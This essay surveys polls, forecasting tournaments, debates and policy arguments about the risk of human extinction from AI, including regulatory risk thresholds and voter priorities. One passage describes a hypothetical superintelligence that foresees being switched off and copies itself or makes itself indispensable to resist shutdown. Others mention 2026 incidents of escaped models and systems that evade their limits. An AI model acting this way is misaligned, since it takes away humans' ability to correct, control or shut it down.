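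People were asked about their previous knowledge only after the event, so someone surprised by the talk might have decided in hindsight that they had known little. Surprise would then have produced both the "newcomer" label and the higher estimate, and the pattern in the table would partly reflect that surprise rather than what people had known beforehand.

### Months of argument in the tournament

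The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament gave participants much more time to persuade each other. Karger and colleagues report that after four months of argument, with rewards for persuasive reasoning, neither the AI experts nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views. By the end, the AI experts still thought extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did.

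Lasting disagreement is odd if people treat one another's opinions as evidence. Suppose two careful forecasters start with estimates of 3% and 0.4%, and each thinks the other is intelligent and honest. When they learn that they disagree, each should suspect that the other knows something they don't, and both should move towards the middle. Reading each other's reasons for four months should bring them closer still.

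Karger and colleagues think their results would be less surprising if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed. People have less reason to guard against this bias when forecasting events in 2100, because a mistake won't soon embarrass them as it would in a forecast about next year. In support, Karger and colleagues note that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future.

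That pattern also has an innocent explanation. A person who expects dangerous AI to arrive in the 2040s should give an ordinary forecast for 2024 and an alarming one for 2100. The superforecasters also barely changed their views, and they were just as unlikely to be embarrassed by their forecasts for 2100. The result shows that the disagreement persisted, but not which side was unreasonable.

The tournament also complicates the lesson of the Harvard event, which is that newcomers are easy to persuade. Many of the superforecasters had probably not studied AI risk before the tournament, yet after months of argument their estimate for extinction was still below 1%. Several differences could explain this. The Harvard audience listened to an advocate for about an hour, while the superforecasters heard from both sides, could look things up and had a record of accuracy to protect. The superforecasters'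 habits may also make them slower to accept a dramatic conclusion. Kestin and Soares measured opinions straight after the talk, so their newcomers might have returned to their earlier views within a month.

### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a public debate in Toronto on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that it does, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. The audience voted before and after the debate.

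About two thirds of the audience agreed with the motion before the debate, and the share was a few percentage points lower afterwards. Under the usual rules of such debates, that drop made the sceptics the winners. The headline "sceptics win AI debate" would therefore have been true, even though a clear majority of the audience still agreed with the motion.

This audience heard both sides at equal length and became slightly less worried, while the Harvard audience heard one advocate and a moderator and became more worried. Balance may not explain the difference, because the events took place nearly three years apart, in different countries and with different speakers. Both audiences had also chosen to attend. The votes recorded which side listeners took rather than how probable they thought the risk was, so a listener who went from 20% to 5% might have voted yes both times, while one who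 went from 2% to 1% might have changed sides.

### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

Some critics care less about whether AI warnings persuade people than about which problems the warnings distract them from. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie argue in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* that focusing on extinction in the distant future may keep society from dealing with the harm that AI does now. They treat concern as limited, so that worrying more about one danger means worrying less about another.

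Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, they randomly assigned people to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described present problems such as biased decisions, or described its benefits. Participants then said how concerned they were about various risks.

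Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but did not make them less concerned about present harms. Participants were much more concerned about present harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they had read. These experiments assigned headlines at random, so they are better evidence of cause and effect than the Harvard event or the Munk Debate. They show that even a few headlines can raise concern, at least for a few minutes.

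These results are strong evidence against the idea that individuals have a fixed supply of worry about AI. But people answering a questionnaire can call every risk serious without having to choose between them, while newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. The critics may be right that extinction takes up some of that space and time which would otherwise go to present harms. Testing this would mean tracking what newspapers print and legislators debate after a wave of warnings like the one in September 2026.

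## The argument over how much weight a small chance deserves

People who argue that a small chance of extinction deserves attention usually start with the expected loss. About 8.2 billion people are alive today, so a 2% chance that AI kills everyone is an expected loss of 164 million lives. They use this figure to compare an unlikely disaster with harms that happen every year. It is not a prediction of how many people will die, since the example allows only for everyone dying or no one dying.

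The table applies the calculation to four of the survey medians for extinction from AI by 2100, assuming a constant population of 8.2 billion. The last column spreads the risk evenly over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100.

| Estimate | Who gave it | Expected deaths | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | American adults, 2023 | 1.2 billion | 1 in 460 |
| 2% | College graduates, as a percentage | 164 million | 1 in 3,700 |
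| 0.38% | Superforecasters | 31 million | 1 in 19,000 |
| 1 in 30 million | The same graduates, in odds | 270 | 1 in 2.2 billion |

Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide. A 2% chance, spread over 74 years, amounts to about 2.2 million expected deaths a year, nearly twice the number killed on the roads. A 0.38% chance amounts to about 420,000 a year, roughly a third of road deaths. Someone who gives either estimate can easily defend calling the chance very low but still concerning.

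If the chance is 1 in 30 million, the expected loss is fewer than four deaths a year. A government could save more lives by fixing a few dangerous road junctions. Anyone who accepts this estimate and still thinks the risk deserves much money or attention needs a reason other than the expected number of deaths.

One possible reason is that extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. If humanity would otherwise have 100 trillion more people, a 1 in 30 million chance of extinction is an expected loss of about 3.3 million lives. Another is that extinction is final. Survivors of any smaller disaster can rebuild and learn from it, so extinction may be worse than its death toll alone would make it. Both reasons depend on values, and the studies by Schubert, Caviola and Faber suggest that many people don't hold those values without prompting.

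### Limits for reactors and aircraft

After Evan Hubinger gave his estimate, Axios pointed out that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk of disaster from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. The graduates' estimate of 2% by 2100 is much lower, so it is less obvious whether a regulator would accept that risk.

Regulators usually set limits per year or per hour. If the yearly risk is constant, a 2% risk over 74 years corresponds to a yearly risk of

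1 − (1 − 0.02)^(1/74) ≈ 0.00027, or about 1 in 3,700.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes the limits that several industries use. British nuclear regulators call a plant's risk to a member of the public "unacceptable" if the yearly chance of death is above 1 in 10,000, and "broadly acceptable" if it is below 1 in a million. Since extinction would kill everyone, each person's chance of dying that way is the same as the chance of extinction. A 2% risk by 2100, spread evenly over the years until then, would therefore be nearly three times the upper limit. On the same basis, the superforecasters' 0.38% falls between the two limits, and 1 in 30 million is about 2,000 times smaller than the lower limit.

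The United States sets safety goals for nuclear reactors instead of strict limits. Under the goal described in *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2000), reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden death from other accidents. *Affirmative safety* (2024), a paper on managing the risks of AI, explains in a footnote that this does not mean a 0.1% chance of a fatal reactor accident. Accidents of all kinds killed roughly 1 American in 2,000 each year when the regulator adopted the goal in 1986, so the goal allows an added risk of about 1 in 2 million a year. A yearly extinction risk of 1 in 3,700 is about 540 times higher.

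American regulators also aim for less than one case of serious damage to a reactor's core per 10,000 years of operation. This target is a poor benchmark for extinction, because core damage doesn't necessarily kill anyone. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 caused no known deaths.

Comparisons with aircraft can mislead even more. Under American rules, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The 1 in 3,700 figure is per year, so a campaigner who compared the two directly would be wrong to conclude that AI is 270,000 times too dangerous. The aircraft limit also covers only one kind of failure. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the overall objective is less than one accident per 10 million hours. Engineers divide this among an assumed 100 kinds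 of failure that could each cause a fatal accident.

A 2% risk by 2100 is about 1 in 32 million per hour, which would meet the objective for a whole aircraft. But passengers spend little time in the air, whereas everyone would be exposed to the AI risk all year. Someone who flies 20 hours a year in aircraft that just meet the objective has about a 1 in 500,000 chance of being in an accident that year. The AI risk over the same year would be about 135 times as high.

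These comparisons are imperfect. The public's 2% is far less reliable than an engineer's estimate for a reactor. The risk from AI probably isn't constant, since people who fear extinction mostly fear systems that don't exist yet. Risk limits also depend on benefits. The American nuclear goals compare the risk of nuclear power with that of other ways of generating electricity, and people might accept more risk from AI if they expected it to cure cancer.

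Regulators would presumably tolerate a much smaller chance of extinction from AI than of a reactor meltdown, because even the worst reactor accident would leave nearly all of humanity alive. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, makes this argument in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025). He starts from an acceptable meltdown risk of one in ten million a year and suggests that the acceptable risk of extinction should be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow.

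Russell's multiples imply a current extinction risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year, or roughly 7% by 2100. His figure for meltdowns is 1,000 times stricter than the American goal for core damage. If we start from the American goal and keep his ratios, the acceptable risk of extinction is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million a year. The public's 2% would still be 27 to 270 times too high, but the estimate of 1 in 30 million would meet even Russell's strictest limit.

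In February 2026, Russell told NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, that governments should set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence. Koessler and colleagues agree that regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set such limits. But they advised in 2024 that the limits should only inform decisions about AI, because risk estimates were still highly unreliable. Regulators also have no obvious model to copy. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that industries calculate acceptable risk in very different ways.

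### Whether the numbers are good enough for policy

Some critics reject the calculation altogether because they don't trust the probabilities. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for extinction from AI.

One way to estimate a probability is to count similar events, as insurers do with car accidents, but nothing similar enough to extinction from AI has ever happened. A second is to calculate it from a reliable theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and know how much rarer larger ones are. There is no comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond. A third is to rely on a forecaster's judgement, which might be justified if the forecaster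 has a good record on other questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why a good record isn't enough to establish that a forecaster judges small risks accurately. In it, one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event. Another does the same but never goes below 1%, even for events with a one-in-a-million chance. The second forecaster exaggerates small risks enormously, but such events almost never happen, so the error hardly affects the forecaster's score. Showing with confidence which forecaster was better would take roughly a hundred million to a trillion forecasts, depending on the scoring method.

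Some people who give high estimates agree that the numbers are poorly supported. According to Axios, Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess".

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on these estimates, because restrictions burden people who may reasonably reject them, such as companies that rely on freely available models. They recommend policies that would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible.

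This argument shows that nobody should treat 2% as a measurement, but it doesn't show that the true risk is low. A reader who commented on the essay objected that uncertainty means the risk could be higher as well as lower, and suggested that policies should also do more good than harm if it turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI would probably increase the risk of extinction, but this judgement is no easier to verify than the forecasts they reject.

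The more important disagreement is about who has to prove their case. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on those who want restrictions. In nuclear power and aviation, companies usually have to show that their products are safe enough before they can operate. If AI developers had to show that their systems carried less than a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, the lack of reliable estimates would prevent them from building anything. The same uncertainty can therefore support either freedom to develop AI or a ban, depending on which side has the burden of proof.

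Cass Sunstein, whose work on probability neglect warns against fear that ignores the odds, proposed a middle position in 2007. Under his "catastrophic harm precautionary principle", special precautions can make sense even if regulators can't reliably estimate a catastrophe's probability. He compares them to insurance. But he insists that regulators consider what the precautions cost and whether they create dangers of their own, because a rule against every possible catastrophe would forbid both action and inaction. His principle could justify a cheap precaution such as making companies report serious incidents. Whether it justifies stopping AI development depends on how much would be lost by stopping, which people also dispute.

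Averaging also makes it hard to dismiss a high estimate just because it is doubtful. Suppose someone thinks there is a one in ten chance that the 2% estimate is right and a nine in ten chance that 1 in 30 million is right. Averaging the two gives a probability of extinction of about 0.2%, almost all of it from the higher estimate. That is an expected loss of 16 million lives.

### Tiny chances of vast harm

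That calculation can also go badly wrong. Someone could invent an even more frightening prediction and ask her to give it a small weight too. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging". In a version that Nick Bostrom published in 2009, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a far larger sum. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the offer. He can always name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet, however small the chance that he is telling the truth.

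Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar objection using Pascal's original wager, which holds that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness is reason enough to believe in God. If extinction is an unimaginably large loss because it prevents every future life, then any chance of it, however small, would seem to outweigh every other problem. They think this reasoning strongly influences people who work on AI safety.

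The objection is strongest against the 1 in 30 million estimate. With 100 trillion future people, the expected loss at those odds was 3.3 million lives. Someone could cut the probability to 1 in 30 billion and get the same expected loss by assuming a thousand times as many future people. Nobody has good evidence about either number, so people can use the calculation to justify almost any conclusion.

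The argument for dismissing small chances is much weaker at 2% or 0.38%, since people ordinarily insure against or regulate risks of this size. Concern at these levels also doesn't depend on counting future generations, because the expected deaths among people alive today are already in the millions. Narayanan and Kapoor write that even a 1% risk to billions of lives would imply drastic policies, so they concentrate on whether the percentage has any basis.

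Even a small chance can justify a modest precaution. According to 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that an asteroid causes human extinction at about one in a million. Governments still pay astronomers to look for dangerous asteroids. The searches are cheap compared with most government programmes and can also give warning of smaller impacts, which are much more likely. So even someone who puts the AI risk at 1 in 30 million could support cheap safety measures that also reduce ordinary harms, such as better protection against cyberattacks.

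### Whether people would stop it in time

Other objections concern the probability itself. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues reconstruct three arguments that critics often make in the media and test each step. They conclude that none justifies dismissing the risk. Uuk worked at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the danger, but readers can judge the reasoning for themselves.

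One argument is that people would have many chances to intervene. Before a superintelligence could kill everyone, people would have to build it, give it control of the resources it needs, and let it reach dangerous weapons. The psychologist Steven Pinker's answer to an all-powerful malevolent computer was not to build one. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. Schmidt has since called AI an existential risk, mainly because people might misuse it.

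Swoboda and colleagues reply that if a system were far more intelligent than people, it could predict that they would try to switch it off. It might copy itself to other computers, or become so important to power grids and banks that shutting it down would cause a disaster. Swoboda and colleagues think people have a better chance of stopping such a system before anyone builds it. But people would have to recognise the danger in time and agree to stop, and no leading laboratory joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute's open letter called for in 2023.

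This reply assumes that the superintelligence has nearly unlimited abilities, which is part of what sceptics doubt. The incidents of 2026 give each side some support. Anthropic was slow to notice what its models had done, but the models did not resist once the companies stepped in.

The second argument, from "human frailty", is that AI becomes dangerous only when people are careless, greedy or malicious. If so, society could reduce the danger by dealing with those familiar failings and wouldn't need to study an AI takeover. The misunderstanding with a contractor that led to Anthropic's incidents fits the claim that the danger comes from human failings well. Swoboda and colleagues accept that reducing human error would prevent many serious harms, but argue that researchers may have to study the extreme scenarios to find out which errors matter most.

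*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen and colleagues, describes four ways humanity might survive AI. Technical barriers or a ban on AI research might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. If AI did become extremely powerful, its goals might not lead it to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any systems whose goals would.

Suppose someone thinks each of the four safeguards has the same chance of saving humanity if the others fail. To put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 2%, they must give each safeguard about a 62% chance of working. To put it at 1 in 30 million, they must give each about 98.6%. A person could reasonably hold the first view without much confidence in any one safeguard, but the second requires near-certainty about all four or complete confidence in one. Most people who wrote 1 in 30 million probably never thought about it this way.

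### Whether talk of doom distracts from present harms

The third argument Swoboda and colleagues examine is that warnings about extinction distract from the harm AI does now. A 2023 editorial in the journal Nature made this argument and added that the warnings encourage countries to race each other and allow a small group of technology executives to dominate the debate. Tim van Erven, who regretted taking part in the AI Impacts survey, told Scientific American that vague talk of extinction served as a "smokescreen" for more urgent problems.

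Katja Grace, who led that survey, replied that the different concerns "all add together" as reasons to be careful. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments support her about individuals.

As an example of how governments have acted, Swoboda and colleagues point to California in 2024, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. If fear of extinction were crowding out other concerns, we would expect the opposite. They also question whether talk of extinction caused the rise in AI investment. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear.

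One state's decisions in one year can't settle the matter, and those decisions predate the surge of attention in September 2026. Swoboda and colleagues also accept that some trade-offs are real. Removing bias from training data, for example, may do little to prevent a loss of control, so a laboratory with a limited budget has to choose. Other measures help with both problems. If the law required companies to test their models and report incidents, those tests and reports could reveal a biased system as well as one that evades its limits.

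### Whether the warnings are marketing

Many of the loudest warnings come from people who sell AI, and these warnings might attract investors by making the technology seem powerful. The Express Tribune reported that in the Politico poll of September 2026, about half of Americans thought AI leaders believed their own warnings, 26% thought the warnings were marketing, and the remaining quarter or so chose neither answer.

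In *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, Landymore (2026) calls the doubters a "loud minority" and writes that the public is "buying" what AI leaders tell them. The poll doesn't quite show that, because a person can think the leaders are sincere but wrong, or that they are exaggerating a real danger to attract investors.

The leaders' own estimates are high. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25% in 2025, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said 10%. Industries rarely talk like this. Swoboda and colleagues note that tobacco and energy companies typically played down the dangers of their products, and that frightening the public is a risky strategy for a company that wants to avoid regulation. But an established company might welcome rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

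Some people who give similar warnings have no AI product to sell. In February 2026 Russell said that governments were letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", as Bove (2026) reported in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*. He also told NDTV that the head of one AI company had privately told him the best case would be a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, because it would make governments regulate. A private remark can't be advertising, though Russell is the only source for it. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, urged employees who care about safety to leave the leading companies, advice that is unlikely to promote those companies.

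Sincerity is still weak evidence that the danger is real. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and then work among others who believe the same. Such people could sincerely overestimate both its promise and its danger. This is also partly true of independent academics who have spent years on AI safety.

Warnings may also persuade fewer people than their fame suggests. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes tests in which the company cited others' warnings as a reason to worry about catastrophic risks. The messages failed to make a convincing case. The tests took place before the September warnings, which may have been more persuasive because they came from inside the AI companies.

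### Lost benefits and the race with China

Slowing AI down would also do harm. If AI speeds up medical research, a delay could mean people die of diseases that AI would have helped to cure. Expected loss is a rough way to compare the harm from delay with the risk from AI.

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, for illustration, that a one-year delay in AI development postpones medical advances that would have prevented 5% of one year's deaths, or 3 million. To save as many expected lives, the delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.037 percentage points.

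| Estimate of extinction by 2100 | How much of the risk a one-year delay must remove |
|---|---|
| 2% | About one fiftieth |
| 0.38% | About a tenth |
| 1 in 30 million | More than all of it |

Someone who accepts the 2% estimate could therefore support a delay even if it reduced the risk only slightly, while someone who accepts 1 in 30 million should oppose it unless they also count future generations or expect much smaller medical benefits. But the calculation doesn't cover whether a delay would reduce the risk at all. That depends on what people do with the extra time, and if companies wait a year and then continue as before, the risk might not fall.

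The most influential objection in Washington is that a slowdown would help China. President Trump has resisted slowing AI development for this reason, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). On 14 September 2026, less than a week after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported.

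Trump's tone later softened, and he moved from dismissing the danger to arguing about the drawbacks of dealing with it. On 4 October he announced a task force on AI, and in early November Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China. But on 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", though he accepted that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management.

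Several company leaders have moved towards supporting a slowdown. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging the leading American AI companies to cooperate in slowing development, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed it, Landymore reports. In October 2025, neither Amodei nor Altman had signed a letter from Russell and about 800 others calling for a ban on superintelligence.

Russell believes that the heads of the main AI companies all want to "disarm" but can't do so alone, because a company that stopped would lose its lead to competitors and its investors would replace its chief executive. If he is right, the head of a company can sincerely believe its work is dangerous and continue anyway. An agreement among American companies would solve only part of the problem, because it wouldn't bind companies in China.

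The strength of the China objection depends on the main danger from AI. If it is misuse, such as a hostile government using AI for cyberattacks, a lead over that government could make a country safer. If it is loss of control, building the technology first offers little protection, since a system that escapes its makers could harm them as well. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without better ways of making it behave as intended.

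Each side may also use the other's speed as a reason to take fewer precautions. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that this has already happened, and that the logic of an arms race has replaced the kind of agreed risk limits that nuclear engineers developed during the Cold War. But China may be less opposed to restrictions than the argument assumes. Bove writes that it has regulated AI more strictly than the United States has. However, rules on how companies use AI at home don't show that China would agree to slow its most advanced research, and without inspections neither country could be sure that the other had slowed down.

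People can accept the race argument even if they think the danger is high. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% might still want the United States to keep developing AI if they think China would take even fewer precautions. A slowdown might also appeal to someone who puts the chance at 1%, if they think China would agree to one.

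## What people would give up, and how high they rank the issue

Most Americans want AI development to slow down, but few count AI among the issues that matter most to them. That seems true even of voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction.

### Stop, slow down or carry on

How many Americans want to halt AI development depends largely on what other choices a pollster offers them.

| Pollster | Date | Choices | Share for a halt |
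|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | September–October 2025 | Support or oppose an immediate pause until there is proof of safety | Just under two thirds |
| Public First, for Politico | September 2026 | Pause or continue | 48% |
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | Four options, including "stop" and "slow down" | 30% |

Bryson Gillette asked people about a pause separately from other approaches, and they could support more than one. Nearly three quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, so more than a third must have supported both that and a pause.

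When Public First asked people to choose, 48% said that AI was "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted them to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits, according to The Express Tribune. Neither answer suited people who wanted development to slow but not stop. The Quinnipiac University Poll offered that option, and 47% chose it. Another 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and the other 23% chose one of the two remaining options or had no opinion. CBS News also concluded from its September poll that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

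Support for a halt seems to have depended more on the answer options than on the news. The highest figure is from a year before September 2026, when the warnings were front-page news. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for a ban on more powerful AI also depended on the alternative offered.

The Bryson Gillette survey warrants extra care because its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for a pause. The questionnaire did describe benefits as well as risks, and 83% of respondents thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop AI as capable as human experts. But asking about a pause without offering an alternative tends to produce a high figure, which is what a campaigner would want. Quinnipiac found 77% in favour of stopping or slowing down, so the institute's survey isn't the only evidence that people prefer caution.

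Not everyone who sees a risk wants a pause. In the Politico poll, 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, but only 44% wanted a pause. So at least 16% saw the risk but did not choose a pause. Among Harris voters, the figures were 70% and 58%, so at least 12% did the same. Some of these people may have wanted a slowdown instead, and others may have thought the benefits worth the risk.

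### What a slowdown would cost

Quinnipiac also asked whether AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% were in favour and 9% against. Slower development would not be a sacrifice for most Americans, because they already want it. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly.

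A better test is whether people would give up something they value, such as a lead over China. Two polls mentioned this trade-off, with very different results. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters favoured careful development to manage the risks, while two in ten preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that a Politico poll nine months later found Americans "split" on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind.

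Caution probably did worse in the later poll because Politico's question explicitly mentioned that the United States could lose its lead, while voters could choose Fox's careful option and still assume that the country would stay ahead. The September warnings can't explain the difference, since they should have made people more cautious. If the explanation based on wording is right, much of the support for caution depends on people not having to give anything up for it.

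Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten American adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China. But people rated each aim separately and didn't have to choose between them. Politico's poll did make respondents choose, and the results were much closer.

### Where AI ranks among voters' concerns

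The Argument's poll of registered voters in May and June 2026 asked how likely people thought extinction was and which issues mattered most to them. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, 6% named AI as one of their top two issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but did not name AI. The other figures in the table are calculated from these three by subtraction.

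| | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think extinction from AI likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| All other voters | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two issues (2 out of 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 out of 73). Believing that AI will probably end the human race therefore seems to have made little difference to how high people ranked it. The published figures are rounded to whole numbers, so the true shares could be anywhere from 4% to 11% in the first group and from 3% to 8% in the second.

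The title's "don't care" is too strong, because the 25% would include someone who ranked AI third. The table also suggests that about two thirds of the voters who put AI in their top two didn't think extinction likely. They may have been worried about jobs or data centres, or thought that even a small chance of extinction made AI a priority. So the 6% doesn't measure how many voters make extinction a priority.

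The Argument's poll came before the warnings of September 2026. The best later evidence on how people rank the issue comes from another AP-NORC survey, which polled 1,119 adults from 8 to 12 October. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (Ardent, 2026) reports the share who counted each issue among the most important for their vote.

| Issue | Share |
|---|---|
| The economy | 85% |
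| The cost of living | 84% |
| Health care | 69% |
| The war with Iran | 64% |
| Artificial intelligence | 35% |

The difference between 6% and 35% does not show that AI became a higher priority, because the two figures are not directly comparable. These five shares add up to 337%, so the average respondent chose more than three of the five issues, whereas The Argument counted only two. Many voters may have had AI fourth or fifth on their list all along. Finding out whether the September warnings moved AI up would require repeating The Argument's question.

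Other polls before November's congressional midterm elections also found the economy at the top of voters' concerns. The Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports that 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote. Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the economy, health care and the Iran war as voters' leading priorities.

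The Associated Press also surveyed about 80,000 voters across all 50 states for the 2026 midterms, according to PBS News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). About four in ten said the economy was the country's most important issue, and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026) reports. That left about three in ten for all other issues combined, including AI.

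### Why a likely extinction can rank so low

Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger remains theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives. If so, we would expect people to care most about the effects of AI they can already see. Their poll partly supports this. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering or manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI so far.

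Data centres are another visible part of AI, unlike the risk of extinction. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 72% opposed building one in their community. Tamilla Triantoro of Quinnipiac said that AI "faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address". Gallup found in October that 30% of registered voters rated data-centre construction extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran.

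People may also rank AI low because they think the danger is far off. In Rethink Priorities' poll of April 2023, more than half of the adults who thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years did not think it that likely within ten. Members of the House of Representatives serve two-year terms, so a voter could reasonably leave a danger in the 2050s to a later election. If this is the main explanation, people who expect a catastrophe soon should rank AI much higher than people who expect one late in the century.

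Many Americans also expect AI to harm other people more than themselves. GovTech's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026) reports that in Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities in general, while 30% feared it would make their own job obsolete. In a YouGov (2026) poll from 29 May to 1 June, more people expected AI to hurt the economy than to help it, but they were split over its effect on their own lives. The two job figures are compatible, since losing even one job in ten would be a disaster for the labour market. Extinction would spare nobody, so this distinction between harm to others and harm to oneself should not apply to it, though people may still picture it happening to somebody else.

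Jain expects opinion to move quickly once the danger feels real. He compares the issue to abortion, where polls gave little sign of how badly the end of Roe v. Wade would hurt Republicans until it happened. The summer's escaped models and September's warnings may have been a small test of this idea, and one measure hardly moved. YouGov found just before the summer that 65% thought AI was advancing too quickly, and AP-NORC found 64% at the end of September. The two organisations worded their questions differently, so a modest change could have gone unnoticed. The incidents also did no visible harm to ordinary people, so they are a poor test of how opinion would respond to a real disaster.

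Alternatively, people may be worried but unable to see what to do about it. If so, polls should show strong support for action but little faith that anyone will take it, and they do. In a Fox News poll, 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026) cites this result alongside a 2024 Pew survey in which 58% said the government had not gone far enough in regulating AI. Bryson Gillette found that 67% expected somebody to build superhuman AI, and half expected companies to develop expert-level AI, which is less advanced, with minimal safeguards. Among people who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects, 30% trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, compared with 20% of all adults.

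Voters also have little reason to base their vote on AI if they see no difference between the parties. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans, and 39% said neither would do a good job. Someone in that last group could be very afraid of AI and still vote based on health care. This would better explain why AI ranks low when people are asked what decides their vote than why it ranks low when they are asked which issues matter most. If this is right, AI should rank higher if the parties come to disagree clearly about it, even if nobody's estimate of the danger changes.

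Perhaps the simplest explanation is that people have more pressing problems. Someone who can't pay the rent this month will worry about that first, whatever they think will happen to humanity. This fits the autumn polls, where the economy and the cost of living dominated every time. AI also ranked much higher when people could choose many issues than when they could choose two, although the same would be true of any moderately important issue. Even among the dangers of AI, nearer worries can come first. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. If this explanation is right, AI should move up the list when prices stop rising, even without any news about AI.

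All these explanations assume that the 27% meant what they said. But some people may have called extinction likely to express dislike of AI or the companies developing it. Quinnipiac found that 45% of Americans had no trust at all in those companies' leaders, which suggests that such dislike is common. Answers given for this reason should have little influence on a person's other choices, which fits the small difference between 7% and 5% in The Argument's poll. They should also be much the same for every danger a pollster mentions, because people can express the same dislike in response to each question.

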